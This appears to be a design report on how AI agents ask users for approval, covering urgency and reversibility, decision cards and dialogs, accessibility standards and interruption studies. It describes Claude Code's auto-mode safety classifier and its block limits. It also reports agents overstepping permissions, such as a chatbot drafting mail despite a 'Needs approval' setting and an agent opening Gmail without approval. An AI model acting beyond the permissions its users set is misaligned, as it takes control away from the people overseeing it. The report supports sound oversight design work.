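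In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules. It then allows most file reading and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the second model, called the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to run a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then reason more closely about whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files or web pages the agent has read, so hidden instructions in a web page can't reach it directly.

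By default, the classifier blocks production releases, mass deletions in cloud storage, transfers of sensitive data to outside services, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Saying "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a code project) doesn't clear a block, because the user has to name the branch. Saying "don't push" makes the classifier block pushes, but that block can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a standing rule for any action the user wants to be certain is forbidden.

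When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries something else. The user sees a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the action in that prompt turns auto mode on again.

This fallback catches an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier blocks as dangerous. If the classifier blocks one in ten of the actions it checks, it reaches the twentieth block after about 200 actions. But a harmful action that the classifier approves doesn't increase either count. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

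Claude Code also has an ambient signal, a status bar that shows the current mode. Users can see from it what the agent may do without asking, but not whether anything has gone wrong. Knowing the mode matters more now that a session can start in auto mode without the user having chosen it.

### What happens when nobody answers

The main forms differ most in their treatment of silence.

| Form | What triggers it | Does the software hold the action? | Does it interrupt the user? | What happens if nobody answers? |
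|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notification on an Apple device | Information that can wait | No | No | The message stays in the list |
| Time Sensitive notification on an Apple device | An event now or within an hour | No | Yes, even during a Focus | Nothing changes for the action |
| Material snackbar | A low-priority update | No | Slightly | The message disappears within ten seconds |
| Material banner | A medium-priority problem | No | Moderately | The banner stays |
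| Material dialog | A choice the user must make | Yes, when it asks for confirmation | Yes | The app stays blocked |
| Cloudscape one-time card | A single consequential action | Yes | Slightly, by moving keyboard focus to the card without trapping it there | The agent cancels and reports that nothing ran |
| Cloudscape authorization dialog | A tool or command with no standing rule | Yes | Yes, by taking keyboard focus | The agent cancels and reports |
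| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | High-impact actions, or certain sites in watch mode | Yes, for confirmations | Yes, and continuously in watch mode | The agent could sometimes continue without feedback it had asked for |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most edits, commands and network access | Yes | Only within the session | The session waits, but an unattended run denies the action |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that the user's rules and the built-in exceptions don't settle | Yes, during the check and after a block | Only by a notification, until the blocks reach a limit | The block stands and Claude keeps working |

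The entry about ChatGPT agent's behaviour without feedback comes from *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products. Cloudscape and Claude Code treat silence as a refusal. Cloudscape's guidance has no step for reaching the user on another device between waiting and cancelling.

### The urgency-by-reversibility grid

Using both measures gives four cells, and the assistant's four actions fall into one each.

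| | A late answer costs little | A late answer soon costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | **Archive the newsletters.** Act, show an ambient signal and keep an undo available. | **Reserve the free seat.** Act at once, then post a card about buying the ticket. |
| Hard or impossible to undo | **Delete the old mail.** Hold the action and post a card. | **Buy the non-refundable ticket.** Hold the action and open a dialog, or alert the user's phone if they are away. |

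The row determines whether the agent holds the action, and the column determines how forcefully it seeks an answer. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, restorable and compensable actions belong in the top row, and hard-to-recover and irreversible actions belong in the bottom row. An action also belongs in the bottom row if it can be undone but nobody will think to do so, such as archiving the airline's notice of a new departure time along with the newsletters.

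The boundary between the columns depends partly on how quickly the user answers cards. In the earlier example, a dialog cost 80 cents more in attention than a card, and a two-hour wait for an answer about the ticket cost $8 on average, or $4 an hour if the loss grows steadily. A user who takes two hours to reach a card therefore needs the dialog. If the user reliably answers cards within ten minutes, waiting costs at most about 67 cents, which is less than the extra 80 cents for a dialog, so a card is enough. An assistant could estimate the delay from how quickly the user answered recent cards, and should expect a longer delay during meetings.

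Some actions don't clearly belong to one row of the table. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, considers a preview essential for any action that is irreversible, spends any amount of money, or shares information with others. He also suggests that designers stop automating a task if users undo more than 5% of the agent's actions on it. Both are a practitioner's benchmarks, not experimental results. A high undo rate is a good reason to start asking users before acting, but a low rate may only mean that they haven't noticed the mistakes.

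### An irreversible action that can wait

The agent can hold a permanent deletion of mail for a week while it does other work, provided it skips any step that depends on the mail being gone. Designers are tempted to use a dialog because permanent deletion sounds serious, but the quicker answer a dialog gets has no value here.

The designer can still ask the user to take more care when answering. Cloudscape's warning or typed phrase could go inside a card that the user opens when they have time. The effort needed to answer is separate from the timing of the interruption, although products often make a request both harder to answer and more disruptive.

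After a long hold, the request may no longer match the situation when the user approves it. Suppose the assistant lists 4,000 old messages for deletion at nine in the morning, the user approves at four, and a client has meanwhile replied in one of those threads. The assistant should delete only messages that were on the original list and haven't changed since, and ask again about the rest.

If the user never answers, the mail stays. The assistant might mention the card once more in a daily summary and then let it expire.

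### An urgent request to an absent user

If the ticket purchase needs an answer while the user is away from the desk, the assistant should send the request to the user's phone, because the user won't see a dialog on the laptop. A fare that may rise within the hour would meet Apple's test for a Time Sensitive alert. Answering on one device must withdraw the request from the other. Otherwise the user could approve the purchase on the phone, come back to the old dialog on the laptop and buy a second ticket.

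The user may have switched off such alerts or be on a plane, so the assistant also needs a default action for when the user doesn't respond. On the earlier figures, buying the ticket without review has an expected loss of $12, from a 2% chance that a $600 ticket is wrong. Letting the offer go has an expected loss of $8, from a 10% chance that the fare rises by $80, so the assistant shouldn't buy. If the chance of a rise were 20%, that loss would be $16, and buying would be better on average.

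Even then, the assistant can spend $600 only if the user has authorized it beforehand through a standing rule, whatever the arithmetic shows. The rule might allow an economy ticket on Friday for up to $650 if the user hasn't answered five minutes before the fare expires. Without such a rule, the assistant can look for an option that is easier to reverse, such as a longer reservation or a refundable fare whose deposit the user has already approved.

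### Rules for escalating a request

An assistant should start with the quietest form likely to get an answer in time and become more forceful as the deadline approaches. It shouldn't escalate just because the user hasn't answered. The deletion in the old-mail card is no more urgent after three days of waiting, so turning the card into a dialog would only interrupt a user who had sensibly put other things first.

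For the 20-minute seat reservation, the designer should time the alert by counting back from the expiry. If this user usually takes six minutes to answer a phone alert, an answer to one sent at minute 15 will often come too late. The assistant could instead check after ten minutes whether the user is at the computer, then open a dialog if they are or alert the phone if they aren't. Once the reservation lapses, the dialog should close and leave a line in the conversation explaining what happened.

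The agent also shouldn't be completely free to label its own requests urgent. It may misjudge a deadline, and a message like "only two seats left" on a web page may mislead it. Apple lets users overrule developers' claims of urgency, and an agent's interface can similarly let them switch off dialogs for one type of request.

Claude Code's limits of three and twenty blocks illustrate another kind of escalation, triggered by a pattern of failures. This kind suits problems that no single request would reveal. A travel assistant could likewise stop and ask what the user wants after they reject three flights in a row.

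### Rules for batching

Batching reduces interruptions by presenting several requests together, as Apple's scheduled summaries do for ordinary notifications. It also helps with messages that need no answer. Material Design allows only one snackbar at a time, so twelve separate messages about archived newsletters would occupy the bottom of the screen for 48 seconds to two minutes. One line with a running total would serve the same purpose.

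Designers have to distinguish between reducing interruptions and reducing the number of decisions. In Cloudscape Design System's pattern for several tools, the user pages through the requests and can approve or skip each one, so ten tools cause one interruption but still require ten decisions. An "Approve all" button reduces the ten decisions to one, but it also makes it easy to approve a harmful request without seeing it.

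Requests should share one button only if a mistake in any of them would have about the same consequence. Fifty newsletters from known senders can be grouped this way, but a message from the airline shouldn't be included with them. A batch also has to reach the user before its earliest deadline, so if a fare reservation lapses at 11:40, the assistant should send that request earlier instead of including it in the noon summary.

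A plan review groups decisions from across a task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user approves a proposed course of action and in the same step chooses whether to review each edit or continue in auto mode. Yocco's target is that users accept more than 85% of plans without changes. Designers should treat this target with caution, because users who have stopped reading plans will also meet it.

### Rules for expiry

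Every request for a decision needs an expiry time and a default. If the action is irreversible, the default should be not to take it unless a standing rule permits it. If the action is easy to reverse, the agent can usually go ahead and keep the undo available. Yocco recommends showing how long the user has to undo an action, such as 15 minutes before a booking becomes final.

An answer that arrives after the expiry time shouldn't start the action. If the user presses Approve on yesterday's fare, the assistant has to check today's price and ask again. Claude Code applies a similar principle when the user switches permission modes while its classifier is reviewing an action. It discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have triggered that review.

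A decision card should expire after hours or days, because a snackbar's ten seconds is far too short for any decision. Permissions should also expire. A user who allows an assistant to buy train tickets during a business trip may not want it to keep doing so after the trip. "Allow for this chat" ends automatically, while "Always allow" lasts until the user remembers to change it.

### Gaps in proposals and products

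Users can't rely on any of these rules if a product's settings don't do what their labels suggest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents, and tested five commercial ones: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and ChatGPT's agent mode. The tests took place mostly in late May and early June 2026, so they predate the changes to the defaults.

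In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set Gmail actions to "Needs approval" and asked for an email. Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Under the grid, a draft doesn't need a prompt because nothing has reached the recipient. But the setting led the user to expect one, and the only stricter option was to block the tool altogether.

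Permission was also hard to withdraw. A new Claude Cowork session started without the old session's access to files, but the old session still had that access if the user returned to it. The researchers found no way to revoke it inside the app. They also found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail there without approval, though the ordinary chatbot needed approval to do so.

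Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either prompting users frequently or relying on an AI reviewer that users can barely see or control. The 21 academic proposals have different weaknesses. Twelve try to reduce the effort of setting permissions, eleven define permissions in a formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none does all three. Only three rely on the user to judge actions as they arise, whereas four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time.

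Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In two others, the system learns from each decision to allow or deny an action, but users have no way to prevent or reverse that learning. If someone presses Allow out of habit, the system makes that choice a standing rule.

The review classifies how users state their permissions, how software interprets them and how it enforces them. It doesn't compare the forms that requests take, their deadlines, or what agents do when nobody answers, so a system could satisfy all three of the researchers' main concerns and still put every request in a dialog.

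### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override that output and bring the system to a safe stop. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but the article doesn't prescribe a badge, card or dialog.

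High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and certain AI components of regulated products such as medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Article 14 would cover an agent that rejects job applications, but normally not an assistant that sorts one person's mail and books their flights.

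## Design specifications: what a badge, a card and a dialog must contain

Article 14 leaves the interface to the designer. A request can take the right form and still fail, for example if the badge is a dot the user can't interpret or the dialog leaves out the price.

Two sets of web accessibility standards cover many of these details exactly. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are testable criteria, graded from A, the minimum, to AAA. WAI-ARIA is a vocabulary of labels that developers attach to parts of a page so that a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, can distinguish a button from a warning. Developers should build to W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2*, because W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) was still a working draft that June. The standards exist for people with disabilities, but they also cover issues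 that arise in every agent's interface, such as when a message may interrupt and where keystrokes go.

### The ambient signal

An agent's ambient signal needs at least four states.

| State | Example | What the text should include |
|---|---|---|
| Working | "Archiving newsletters, 140 of 212" | The task and how far along it is |
| Waiting for you | "Ticket needs your decision by 11:40" | The decision and any deadline |
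| Stuck | "Signed out of the airline's site" | The cause, so that the user can fix it |
| Done | "Archived 200 newsletters, 12 failed" | The result, including anything left undone |

An agent that keeps repeating a failed step can look busy for an hour, so the signal should switch from "working" to "stuck" after a set number of failures or a set time without progress.

The signal should also show when the agent has stopped asking for approval. Shape of AI's *Verification*, part of a library of interface patterns, gives the product Cofounder as an example. Cofounder displays a bright red alert with an icon and the word "dangerous" when a user turns off its "Always Ask" setting.

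W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* defines a status message as a change in content that reports a result, a wait, progress or an error without a change of context, such as a shift in keyboard focus. Developers must mark these messages in the code so that a screen reader can announce them without moving the focus. W3C's example of a wait is a busy program, but a user who can't see the badge also needs to hear when the agent needs an answer.

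If a counter changes from "2 decisions waiting" to "3 decisions waiting" and the developer has marked only the number for screen readers to announce, the user may hear just "three". W3C recommends marking the whole phrase. When "Working" disappears, a sighted user assumes the agent has finished, but a blind user hears nothing. An explicit "Done" helps both, since "Working" might also disappear if the agent crashed.

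A live region is a part of the page whose changes a screen reader announces automatically. Under WAI-ARIA 1.2, the screen reader holds changes to a "polite" region until a suitable moment, such as the end of a sentence or a pause in typing. It announces changes to an "assertive" region immediately, and may discard other announcements still in its queue. In McFarlane's terms, the polite setting produces a mediated interruption and the assertive setting an immediate one. W3C advises against the assertive setting unless the interruption is imperative.

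Nearly every announcement in an ambient signal should use the "polite" setting. If the assistant announced a lapsed airline sign-in assertively, the user might never hear the queued message about the newsletters. W3C also warns against making an application too "chatty", so one announcement at the end of a batch is better than 212 separate ones.

If the interface creates the badge and its message at the same time, the message may appear on screen without a screen reader announcing it. BATI-ITAO's *ARIA live regions* explains that a live region must start empty, and recommends waiting at least two seconds before adding text to one that a script has just created.

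Messages that disappear need a lasting copy. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* allows an email notification to disappear after five seconds because the user can still find the email in the inbox. By the same reasoning, an agent's "Archived 212 newsletters" message and its Undo button can disappear only if the user can still undo the action elsewhere, such as in the agent's log.

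### Colour, and several agents sharing one indicator

A dot that turns from green to amber when the agent needs an answer fails the criterion in W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)*. Colour can't be the only visual means of conveying information or prompting a response, because some people can't distinguish the colours and others use monochrome displays. W3C makes an exception for colours that differ enough in lightness to have a contrast ratio of at least 3:1, but not if the user has to recognise a particular colour, such as green for valid and red for invalid. Users usually have to recognise the colour of a status dot, so it needs a word or a distinct shape too.

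Even people who see the colours may not know what they mean. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, observed seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities using a phone and a computer. Small marks at the top of the phone's screen showed that it was recording the screen or using the microphone. Five participants related the recording mark to the clock it overlapped, and one thought its red colour meant "the time is blocked". Four related the microphone mark to the nearby Wi-Fi or battery icon. The study is too small to show how common these mistakes are, but it suggests that people explain an unfamiliar mark by whatever is next to it. Users might therefore mistake an agent's dot beside a mail icon for a sign of unread mail.

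When several agents work at once, their badges compete for attention and their announcements can interrupt one another. According to guidance from the State of Minnesota, one messaging element is often better than several live regions.

An indicator shared by several agents should show decisions first, in order of deadline, followed by stuck agents, work in progress and finished work. For example, if a travel agent is waiting for an answer about a ticket, a mail agent is archiving newsletters and an expenses agent has just finished, the indicator could read "Travel needs a decision by 11:40, 2 other agents OK" and open into a list with one line per agent. If it showed the latest change instead, "Expenses done" would replace the ticket request. The request should stay at the top until the user answers it or it expires, even if the user opens the list.

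### The fields of a decision card

A user may open a card hours after the agent posted it, so the card has to make sense without the rest of the conversation.

| Field | What the user needs to know | For the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What will happen, in plain words | Buy a plane ticket |
| Object and recipient | What exactly the action affects, and who receives money or data | The 9:15 flight on Friday, October 16, with payment to the airline |
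| Scope | How much the permission covers | One ticket for $600 |
| Undo | Whether the user can reverse the action, how, and until when | No refund |
| Reason | Which instruction led to the request | "You asked to move Thursday's trip to Friday" |
| Deadline and default | When the request expires and what happens then | 11:40, and the agent buys nothing |

Yocco contrasts "Executing API call to cancel_booking(id: 4A7B)" with "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco." The first is precise, but the user can't tell which flight it refers to.

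A raw command may not show the user what it will do. One of Cloudscape Design System's examples is `npm test`, which is short enough to go in the card's title. The command runs whatever script the project's developers have named "test", so it could check the code in one project and erase a database in another. Cloudscape's example adds a description saying that the command runs the unit tests, modifies no files and publishes nothing. In a mail program, `delete(before="2020-01-01", permanent=true)` doesn't show how many messages match, and only the word `permanent` indicates that the user can't get them back.

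A plain description can also be wrong. If the agent writes it, a misunderstanding that causes a wrong action will probably make the description wrong too. The harness should take the recipient, price and number of messages from the tool call. The exact command should remain available in an expandable section, where Cloudscape puts parameters and other details.

Common words can also be misunderstood. Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues connected website "cookies" with food. Three interpreted a request to track them across apps in light of a location request they had just seen. If a ticket card follows a hotel card, a title such as "Confirm the new date?" could cause the same confusion, so each card should name the item it concerns.

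The undo field needs a method and a time limit, because the word "reversible" alone gives the user neither. Cloudscape's card for releasing software, for example, shows that traffic will move to the new version over about ten minutes and that the user can go back to the old one for 24 hours.

Yocco recommends that the reason on the card point to a rule, preference or earlier instruction. The card should also separate what the user asked for from what the agent came up with. If an agent gives "You asked for a clear inbox" as its reason for permanently deleting mail, the statement is true but could hide overreach. If the agent is unsure about something, it should ask about that directly, as in Yocco's example of asking which date "next Tuesday" means. He also suggests showing a score such as "Confidence: 95%", but users can't tell from a score what to check.

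### The choices on a card

The user might want to allow the action once, allow it for the whole task, change it, refuse it, or refuse the agent's whole approach.

The middle option in Cloudscape's permission menu, "Allow for this chat", covers every later use of the same tool in that chat, which can outlast the task. Someone who allows deletions while clearing out old newsletters might go on to sort a client's messages in the same chat, with deletion still allowed. A safer option would include limits, such as "Archive mail from these 14 senders until this task ends". Cloudscape leaves out the menu for one-time decisions, since there is no later action to cover.

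W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) supports giving users the option to change a request. It covers web pages where users make payments or legal commitments, or change or delete stored data. Such a page must do at least one of the following: make the submission reversible, check the user's entries for errors and let them correct any, or let them review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final. An undo link is enough for archived newsletters. For a non-refundable ticket, a card with only Allow and Deny lets the user review the date but not correct it. Yocco's plan preview has an "Edit Plan" button for such corrections, along with a "Handle it Myself" button.

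Many prompts offer only one kind of refusal. If a user refuses to let an agent delete 4,000 messages, the agent may ask to delete 500 instead, or move the mail to the trash and then empty the trash. The user should be able to refuse the action with "Keep these messages" or the approach with "Don't delete any mail during this task", which the harness should enforce as a temporary standing rule.

Johnson and colleagues also recommend supporting people who make decisions with someone else's help. A card could include a button that forwards the request to a relative while the action stays on hold.

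Few cards need all of these choices. The one for the old mail could look like this:

> **Permanently delete 4,000 emails?**
>
> **What:** All mail from before 2020. 3,962 messages are from mailing lists and 38 are from people you have written to. *Show the 38*
>
> **Undo:** Not from your account. Your company's IT department may be able to recover the mail from a backup.
>
> **Why:** You asked for a clear inbox. Deleting old mail is the assistant's own suggestion.
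>
> **Deadline:** None. This request closes on October 14. If you don't answer, the mail stays.
>
> *Buttons:* Delete all 4,000 · Delete only the mailing-list mail · Keep everything · Don't delete any mail during this task

A user won't read 4,000 subject lines but might look at 38, and those 38 are more likely to include the only copy of a contract. The card has no button for allowing further deletions, because that permission is too broad to give in one click.

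Cloudscape moves keyboard focus to a new card's heading. This works when the user has just sent the agent a message and is waiting for a reply. But if the card arrives an hour later, while the user is typing in the same window, moving focus interrupts them mid-sentence. The interface should then leave focus where it is and announce the card through a polite live region.

After the decision, Cloudscape leaves a label in the conversation: "Approved", "Rejected", "Approved automatically" or "Request expired". The "Approved automatically" label lets the user see later which decisions they didn't make.

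### Building the modal prompt

The WAI-ARIA role for a focused modal prompt is `alertdialog`. W3C's *Alert and Message Dialogs Pattern* defines it as a modal dialog that interrupts the user's workflow to communicate an important message and get a response. The `alert` role also triggers an immediate announcement, but it doesn't take focus. A developer could use an alert to report that a fare has risen, but should use an alert dialog to ask whether to buy the ticket.

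An alert dialog needs four things:

- a title that the code identifies as its label;
- a message that the code identifies as its description;
- the property `aria-modal`, set to true;
- keyboard focus that moves inside when the dialog opens and stays there until it closes.

If the description is only "Are you sure?" and the price is in another part of the dialog, a blind user may hear the question and the buttons but not the price. W3C also restricts the modal property to dialogs that visually obscure the rest of the page and prevent everyone from using that content. On any other dialog, the property stops some screen reader users from reaching content that other people can still use. A box above the chat therefore shouldn't have this property if the conversation stays available.

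The initial focus should go to a safe button. W3C advises placing it on an active element, such as a confirmation button. Focusing a confirmation button is risky in an agent's dialog, because the dialog can open while the user is typing and the next press of Enter would buy the ticket. Cloudscape warns against preselecting or focusing the approve button for risky operations. APG Patterns' *Alert Dialog*, an unofficial implementation of W3C's pattern, puts the initial focus on Cancel.

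A stray Enter would then refuse the purchase, and the user could lose the fare without reading the question. To prevent this, the dialog can wait for a pause in typing before it opens. APG Patterns also disables the Escape key for critical confirmations, which prevents accidental dismissal but removes a familiar way to close the dialog. For an agent, it would be better if Escape closed the dialog and turned the request back into a card, with the action still on hold.

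### Button wording and typed confirmation

A button should name its consequence. The user can understand "Buy for $600" without the rest of the dialog, which helps anyone who skims the text or moves through the buttons with a screen reader. "Cancel" is a poor label in a travel program, because under the question "Cancel flight AA123?" it could mean canceling the flight or keeping it. Cloudscape uses the general labels "Allow" and "Cancel" and puts the consequence in the title. This keeps the buttons consistent but relies on the user reading the title.

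Johnson and colleagues found that people can misunderstand what a button is for. Three participants mistook a cookie banner for a login step rather than a privacy choice. One chose Allow because the banner said cookies were needed "to use our site". The researchers recommend making clear what each action leads to.

Cloudscape's typed phrase prevents a stray keystroke from confirming an action, but typing "confirm" doesn't require the user to check anything. Typing the travel date would at least draw attention to a detail that could be wrong. Researchers have tested other ways to make users pay attention to older warnings. Typing is also slow for some people with disabilities, so a typed phrase is a bad match for a short deadline.

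### Time limits and silence

W3C counts the expiry of a request for input as a time limit. Before users encounter the limit, they must be able to turn it off or lengthen it to at least ten times the default. Otherwise, the interface must warn them and give them at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, and it must let them do this at least ten times. If the 30-second cancellation window that Roitman suggests were adjustable, users would have to be able to lengthen it to at least five minutes. Limits longer than 20 hours are exempt, so the week-long mail card complies.

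The airline's 20-minute reservation is different because the assistant can't extend it. W3C accepts a similar limit as essential on a site that returns seats to general sale after two minutes. That site collects the buyer's name and payment details before the two minutes begin. The assistant should likewise settle the passenger, the payment card and the maximum price before it reserves the seat, so that only one decision remains.

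Silence must not count as consent, because the program can't distinguish a user who agrees from one who has stepped away or is still reading. If silence counted, people who need longer to read or use the controls would accidentally approve more actions than others. The agent should not act if the user closes the dialog, loses the connection or runs out of time. It can still act under a standing rule, because the user consented when they made the rule.

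### Whether "approve" should stand out

Designers disagree about how prominent the approve button should be. Yocco puts "Proceed with this Plan" first. One argument for emphasising the button is that most requests are fine, so making it prominent saves time. It also shows people how to continue if they would find a row of identical buttons confusing.

The argument against emphasizing the approve button is that it makes approval look like the only way to continue. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research in which users saw "Accept All" on cookie banners as the only way forward. Their own participants followed the apparent flow of the task even when security notices had no manipulative design, which suggests that plain buttons won't stop people from clicking through.

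Cloudscape's rule covers selection and keyboard focus, so a designer could follow it and still make Allow the only coloured button. Emphasising the refusal button instead could lead users to reject more good purchases.

Shape of AI recommends matching friction to an action's potential harm, scope and reversibility, and the same principle can apply to button styling. A prominent Allow button is reasonable when the agent wants to read a calendar. For the ticket, the two main buttons should look equally important, and the date and price should stand out most because the user needs to check them.

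### The ticket purchase as a bad dialog and a better one

The bad version could come from a developer who simply displays the agent's tool call:

> **Action required**
>
> The assistant wants to run `purchase_fare(offer="7F2K", refundable=false)`. Do you want to continue?
>
> *Buttons:* **OK** (highlighted, with keyboard focus) · Cancel
>
> Continuing automatically in 60 seconds.

The user can't see the date, the price or the destination, and has to work out from `refundable=false` that the purchase is final. "Cancel" might refer to the purchase or the trip. Pressing Enter buys the ticket, and so does leaving the dialog unanswered for a minute.

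A better version uses the same purchase but gives the user something to check:

> **Buy a $600 ticket for Friday, October 16?**
>
> Boston to Chicago, leaving at 9:15 a.m., in your name. Payment by the Visa card ending in 4417.
>
> **The airline won't refund or change this ticket.** Your Thursday ticket stays booked until you cancel it.
>
> You asked to move Thursday's trip to Friday. The airline is holding this seat until 11:40, and the price may rise after that. If you don't answer, the assistant won't buy the ticket.
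>
> *Buttons:* Don't buy (with keyboard focus) · Choose another flight · Buy for $600

The title contains the two facts most worth checking, so a user who reads nothing else still sees them. The line about Thursday's ticket keeps a user who approves the right flight from assuming that the assistant has cancelled the old one. The dialog gives a clock time instead of a countdown because a screen reader could announce every second of a countdown in a live region.

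## Studies of alerts before AI agents: computers, browsers and hospitals

A dialog with a clear title and well-labelled buttons protects users only if they read and understand it. Researchers measured how people respond to alerts in laboratory tasks, web browsers and hospital prescribing systems long before there were AI agents to supervise. Most of the human evidence for graduated design comes from this work. In nearly all of these studies, the people who received the alerts had started the task themselves. An agent asks about steps its user did not start, and it asks more often and about a wider range of things, so the older results don't all carry over.

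### Matching the signal to the value of the message

Graduated design is based on the idea that more valuable messages should have more noticeable signals. In *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*, Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007) compared that approach with giving every message the same signal. They measured a signal's strength by how long people took to notice it.

Their first experiment measured how quickly twelve people noticed ten signals from a small blue circle in the corner of the screen. The participants played a memory game with 64 cards or replaced the zeros in a table of digits, and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed a signal. Three of the signals had detection times that differed reliably from one another. The second experiment used these three to announce hints for the memory game.

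| Signal | What the player saw | Mean time to notice | Hint it announced when signals matched value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A yellow exclamation mark in the circle | 9.25 seconds | A useless remark, such as "Nice weather we're having" |
| Slow zoom | The circle growing and shrinking | 3.39 seconds | A possible pair of cards, correct 40% of the time |
| Follow | A copy of the circle following the mouse pointer | 1.19 seconds | The location of five pairs |

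The participants knew that signals were coming and could earn an extra $10, partly by noticing them. Someone writing a letter would probably take longer than nine seconds to notice a new mark on a badge, and might never notice it. A late or missed signal does no harm when it reports archived newsletters, but a badge is a poor way to warn someone that a seat reservation is about to expire.

In the second experiment, 24 other people played the game in three 17-minute sessions. One session had no hints. In each of the others, 15 hints arrived about 65 seconds apart, and the player had 30 seconds to click the circle and see each one. In one session with hints, the signals matched the hints' value, and in the other every hint came with the slow zoom. The researchers didn't tell the players that the signals could indicate value.

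Players found the hints less annoying and more helpful when the signals matched, although the mix of hints was the same. Of the 20 players in the analysis, 15 preferred the matched session, three preferred the uniform one and two preferred having no hints. But they didn't find measurably more pairs in the matched session or rate the workload differently. Practice and fatigue also affected the scores, so the experiment could have missed a small gain in performance. It is decent evidence that grading makes alerts easier to tolerate, but it doesn't settle whether grading also helps people do the task better.

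The more important result for oversight is that eight of the 20 players worked out the whole scheme, and eight used what they had learned to skip the useless hints. An agent's user would probably learn to skip quiet badges in the same way, which is what the designer wants as long as the agent grades its notices correctly. The researchers knew how useful each hint was because they had written it, but an assistant has to estimate. If it announces the airline's new departure time with the badge it uses for newsletters, a user who trusts the badges is less likely to find the notice than one who checks everything.

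Gluck and colleagues advise caution where estimates of value are unreliable. They also recommend telling users how the signals work, because a quarter of the players never saw any connection and some who saw it didn't trust it.

People may welcome a strong signal if it is nearly always worth their attention. In the first experiment, where the signals carried no message, 82% of participants ranked the circle that followed the pointer as the most annoying. In the second, where the circle could bring the best hints, 35% said without being asked that they liked or loved it. Users might also come to tolerate an assistant's dialogs if it reserves them for things like tickets.

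None of the three signals blocked anything, so the experiment supports grading ambient signals but doesn't show when a dialog is better than a card. Gluck and colleagues also left out four players who had missed unusually many hints, since they might not have seen enough hints to compare the sessions. That's reasonable in a study of annoyance, but people who miss requests would be the most important ones to count in a study of oversight.

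### Waiting for a break in the user's work

Designers can also try to make an interruption less disruptive by timing it well. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) tested this using breakpoints, the boundaries between one unit of activity and the next. Twenty-five people watched recordings of computer tasks and noted the steps in each. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers had recognised, and the worst would be in the middle of a step that few had recognised.

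Sixteen other people then did three kinds of task. During most of them, a full-screen window appeared with a paragraph of news, and they had to choose the right headline from three before going back to work.

| Task | Predicted best moment | Predicted worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | After finishing a correction | During a correction |
| Watch a news clip and summarise it | After writing the summary, before saving it | During the clip |
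| Find a publication online and copy its details | After copying them, before saving | While searching the list of publications |

An experimenter watched each participant's screen from another computer and opened the window by hand. Participants did each kind of task four times, interrupted at the best moment, the worst moment, a random moment or not at all. They rated each experience on scales from 0 to 5.

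According to the paper's results, annoyance was 56% higher when interruptions came at the worst moments than at the best ones. The introduction calls this a 56% reduction, but a 56% rise corresponds to a fall of only 36%. Participants also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no measurable effect on how long they spent on the task or the headline, or on how quickly they got back to work, though the software recorded events only to the second.

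In practice, a designer usually chooses between waiting for a breakpoint and interrupting whenever the message arrives. The evidence for that choice is weaker. Annoyance averaged 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with 16 participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Time pressure was the only rating that differed clearly between the two.

The study therefore gives stronger support for avoiding the worst moments than for finding the best ones. An assistant could avoid many of the worst moments with a simple rule that no dialog opens while the user is typing or watching a video, unless a deadline is close. The window itself also caused part of the problem, because it covered the news clip while the narration continued. Many participants turned the sound down until they had answered. A card at the side of the screen would at least leave the picture visible.

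### Software that finds the breaks

An agent has no experimenter to watch the user's screen. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) describe a program that looks for breakpoints itself, and summarise an experiment with it that they published in 2008. To show a notification, an application sends Oasis a request with a time limit. Oasis monitors the user's activity and releases the notification at the next suitable breakpoint, or when the time runs out. For a programmer, a small breakpoint might come between editing code and testing it, a medium one between two files of the same project, and a large one when they switch to a media player.

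Sixteen students spent about two hours each on programming or drawing diagrams, and each received 16 notifications. When Oasis held notifications until a breakpoint, the students reported 20% less frustration than when notifications appeared immediately, and they acknowledged them 25% faster. Oasis delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average.

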